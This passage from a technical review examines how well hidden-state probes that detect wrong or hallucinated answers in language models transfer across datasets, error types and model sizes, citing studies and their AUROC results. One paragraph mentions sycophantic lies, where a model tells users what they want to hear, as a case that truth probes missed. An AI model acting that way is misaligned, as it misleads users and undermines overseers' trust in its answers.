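No threshold can rescue a probe if the signal on new questions lies along a different direction. Let **Δ** be the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers on the new dataset, and let **v̂** be the old probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The gap between the two averages along the old direction is

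**Δ** · **v̂** = ‖**Δ**‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If cos θ is 0.08, the old probe picks up only 8% of the gap.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a cosine of that size between the directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, compared with up to 0.99 for probes trained on HaluEval itself. An AUROC of 0.18 means the probe ranks a wrong answer above a right one 82% of the time, so a gate using it would mainly withhold right answers. The paper concludes that each dataset has a correctness signal that points in its own direction. HaluEval is weak evidence for this because its signal may mostly reflect the style of the false answers. The paper leaves HaluEval out of its transfer averages.

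The problem also appears with ordinary factual questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* trained correctness probes on each of three datasets and tested them on all three. With Llama 3.2 3B, the probes were more accurate than a rule that always predicts the more common outcome, by 18.9 percentage points on their own datasets and 15.2 on the others. With Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 1.7B, the transferred probes were less accurate than that rule on average. Accuracy depends on the threshold, so a new threshold might have prevented some of these failures.

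Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that probes transferred poorly in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on HaluBench, a mixture of questions from several fields, had an AUROC of 0.80 on that dataset but only 0.48 to 0.60 on five others. Probes trained on medical questions, legal questions or document-based answers scored only 0.31 to 0.35 on HaluBench, but they were no better than chance on their own datasets, so they had learned little that could transfer.

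Training a probe on several datasets at once can help. If two datasets have perpendicular directions of equal length, the average of those directions has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, so one probe can pick up much of both signals. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that joint training raised AUROC on science and common-sense questions by 23 to 42 points in Qwen2 7B, Mistral 7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-2 models, which have had no chat training, gained at most about 5 points.

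*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found something similar for probes that detect false statements in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes transferred well among five types of truth but failed on sycophantic lies, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every type worked on all of them, which shows that a shared direction exists, although finding it took examples of each type. Transfer between the five types and sycophancy was better in base models than in chat models, so chat training can make such signals less similar.

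### From trivia to mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran the most detailed transfer test of probes that use only the model's activations on the question. They applied their TriviaQA direction to five other sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models and the results for the classifiers that used only the question's text.

| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Question text |
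|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The hidden-state direction works well on questions about people and cities, less well on questions about medals, and fails on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps to solve.

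The researchers suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently, but in their own results the direction works well on simple sums such as 5 plus 2. The difficulty seems to be with multi-step problems. When the model has just finished reading such a question, it hasn't worked through the steps yet, and whether it succeeds may depend on mistakes it makes later.

That can't be the whole explanation, because directions trained on each dataset, including GSM8K, gave decent results on new questions from the same dataset. So the hidden states carry some information about whether the model will solve a GSM8K problem, but along a direction that training on trivia doesn't find. Adding more trivia questions to the training set didn't help, so an operator who expects maths problems should train the direction on maths problems.

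The direction learned from TriviaQA transferred best to other datasets, probably because TriviaQA covers many subjects. Directions from the narrower datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to each other, except those from the people and cities datasets, which were more similar. In Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six models, directions transferred well between more pairs of datasets than in any other model.

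### Errors that look like knowledge

Some wrong answers produce almost the same hidden states as right ones, even on familiar kinds of question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near Chicago in training text. That association helps a model answer a question about where he taught law, but it can also lead the model to give Chicago as his birthplace. The researchers call this error an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination is an error such as giving "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned nothing.

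A language model recalls a fact in roughly three steps. Early layers gather information about the subject in the hidden states at the subject's name. Attention in the middle layers carries that information to the last token, and later layers select the answer from it. In an associated error, the model goes through the same steps but selects the wrong piece of information. The Karpathy mistake may be an associated error, because the model connected a well-known AI researcher with a well-known AI paper.

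To tell the two types apart, Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual statements. They then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2.

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of token i before and after the blocking. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and "Chicago" starts with a probability of 0.9. If blocking lowers it to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.10. If blocking lowers it only to 0.8, the divergence is about 0.01, which suggests the name mattered little. The researchers called an error "associated" if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

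Associated errors are selected because they depend strongly on the name, which guarantees some similarity to correct answers. But the similarity extends to measurements that weren't used in the selection. The hidden states at the name are about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, and smaller for unassociated errors. At the last token, the hidden states for correct answers and associated errors overlap, while those for unassociated errors form a cluster that a probe can learn to recognise.

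The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing each type of error from correct answers in Llama. Each detector's training data included examples of the error type it was tested on.

| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
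| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Probes on hidden states detect associated errors somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.69, while the answer's probability does not help detect them. This fits the finding by Phillips and colleagues that a probe can catch some wrong answers that a model repeats consistently. But a model that used such a probe to decide when to abstain would have to withhold many correct answers to catch most of the wrong ones.

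A probe's overall score depends on how common each type of error is in the test. On the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. On the most popular subjects, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. A probe tested mainly on obscure names could therefore score much higher than it would on the well-known people and places that users often ask about.

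Fine-tuning has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made associated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. Afterwards it refused only 33% of new questions of the first type. When they trained it on unassociated errors instead, it refused 82% of new questions of that type, but it refused questions on which it had made associated errors about as often (28%) as questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). The researchers recommend using outside sources to check for associated errors.

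### Whether other features transfer better

A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so a probe can easily learn patterns specific to one dataset. Some researchers have therefore tried smaller sets of features. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) did this for models that read text in images and videos, which might misread a speed limit of 50 as 60. One of their probes uses only the amount of attention each attention head gives to the image while the model writes its answer.

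The researchers measured abstention accuracy, the share of cases in which the system shows a right answer or withholds a wrong one. In tests with Qwen2.5-VL 7B on datasets the probes had trained on, a group of hidden-state probes averaged 75.0% and the attention probe 72.1%. On unseen datasets the attention probe scored higher, and the researchers conclude that attention probes generalise better.

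The attention probe averages about 63% and the hidden-state probes about 62% over the 18 combinations of model, training set and unseen test set for which both have results. A model fine-tuned to judge the answers averages 64% on the same combinations. Self-consistency, which compares five sampled answers and needs labels only to set its threshold, averages 68%.

Yao and colleagues report that the attention probe overtook self-consistency when trained on OCRBench v2, their most varied dataset. But they couldn't run the probe on videos with Gemma 3 12B, so its average for that model excludes videos, while self-consistency's average includes its poor video result. On the two datasets where Gemma has results for both methods, self-consistency did better, at 72.6% against 68.4% and 77.1% against 72.1%. With Qwen, the attention probe led by 1.5 points.

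Attention features don't seem to have a special advantage in text models. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 sets of features on seven datasets of short questions. Probes on raw hidden states and attention did best on data like their training data, but lost much of their lead on other datasets, especially when the format changed, such as from short answers to multiple choice. Probes kept more of their performance when they used compact features, such as the ten highest token probabilities or measures of how widely the hidden states are spread. More complex neural probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

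### Larger models and longer answers

Most tests of transfer use models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained and tested probes on 12 models with up to 72 billion. On TruthfulQA, a simple probe at the last token had an AUROC of 0.63 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.87 for Qwen2.5 72B. On HaluBench, size made little difference, and the same probe averaged 0.88. Similarity between answer texts reached 0.77 on HaluBench in the main comparison, so part of the probe's result may again come from wording.

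Their most pessimistic finding concerns RAGTruth, which contains answers based on supplied documents, with hallucinations marked by experts. They report that all 22 detection methods had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, and they call the problem unsolved. Their own results don't quite match that range, because they list 0.78 for a method that measures how much hidden states vary over ten sampled answers.

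*Grounding Probes* (2026) contradicts the finding more directly. Its linear probes, trained on the hidden states of a separate model that reads the finished answer, scored 0.859 on RAGTruth when averaged over task types. The pooled score was higher, at 0.894, partly because hallucination rates differ between tasks and between models, so recognising the task or the model that wrote the answer helps.

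The amount of training data may explain much of the disagreement. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth examples, 400 of them for training, while *Grounding Probes* used the dataset's training split. With about 100 test examples, chance could move an AUROC by roughly 0.12 in either direction, far too little to explain the difference. Failure after training on a few hundred examples doesn't show that the signal is absent.

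Srey and colleagues tested a harder change, from short benchmark questions to open-ended writing. They trained probes on all seven of their datasets, with no labelled examples of such writing, and applied them to individual claims in texts of up to 512 tokens about people, books, cities, inventions and other subjects. On Qwen3 8B, probes with compact features were among the best methods. On Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, methods that need no training, such as token probabilities or agreement among five samples, were often as good or better. Several probes performed close to chance on particular subjects.

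So a probe trained on short questions is a reasonable starting point for longer answers when no better data exist. Adapting it may not take many labelled examples, since 128 to 256 gave most of a probe's performance on the short benchmarks. Free conversation and exchanges over several turns would change the task again, and Srey and colleagues didn't test them.
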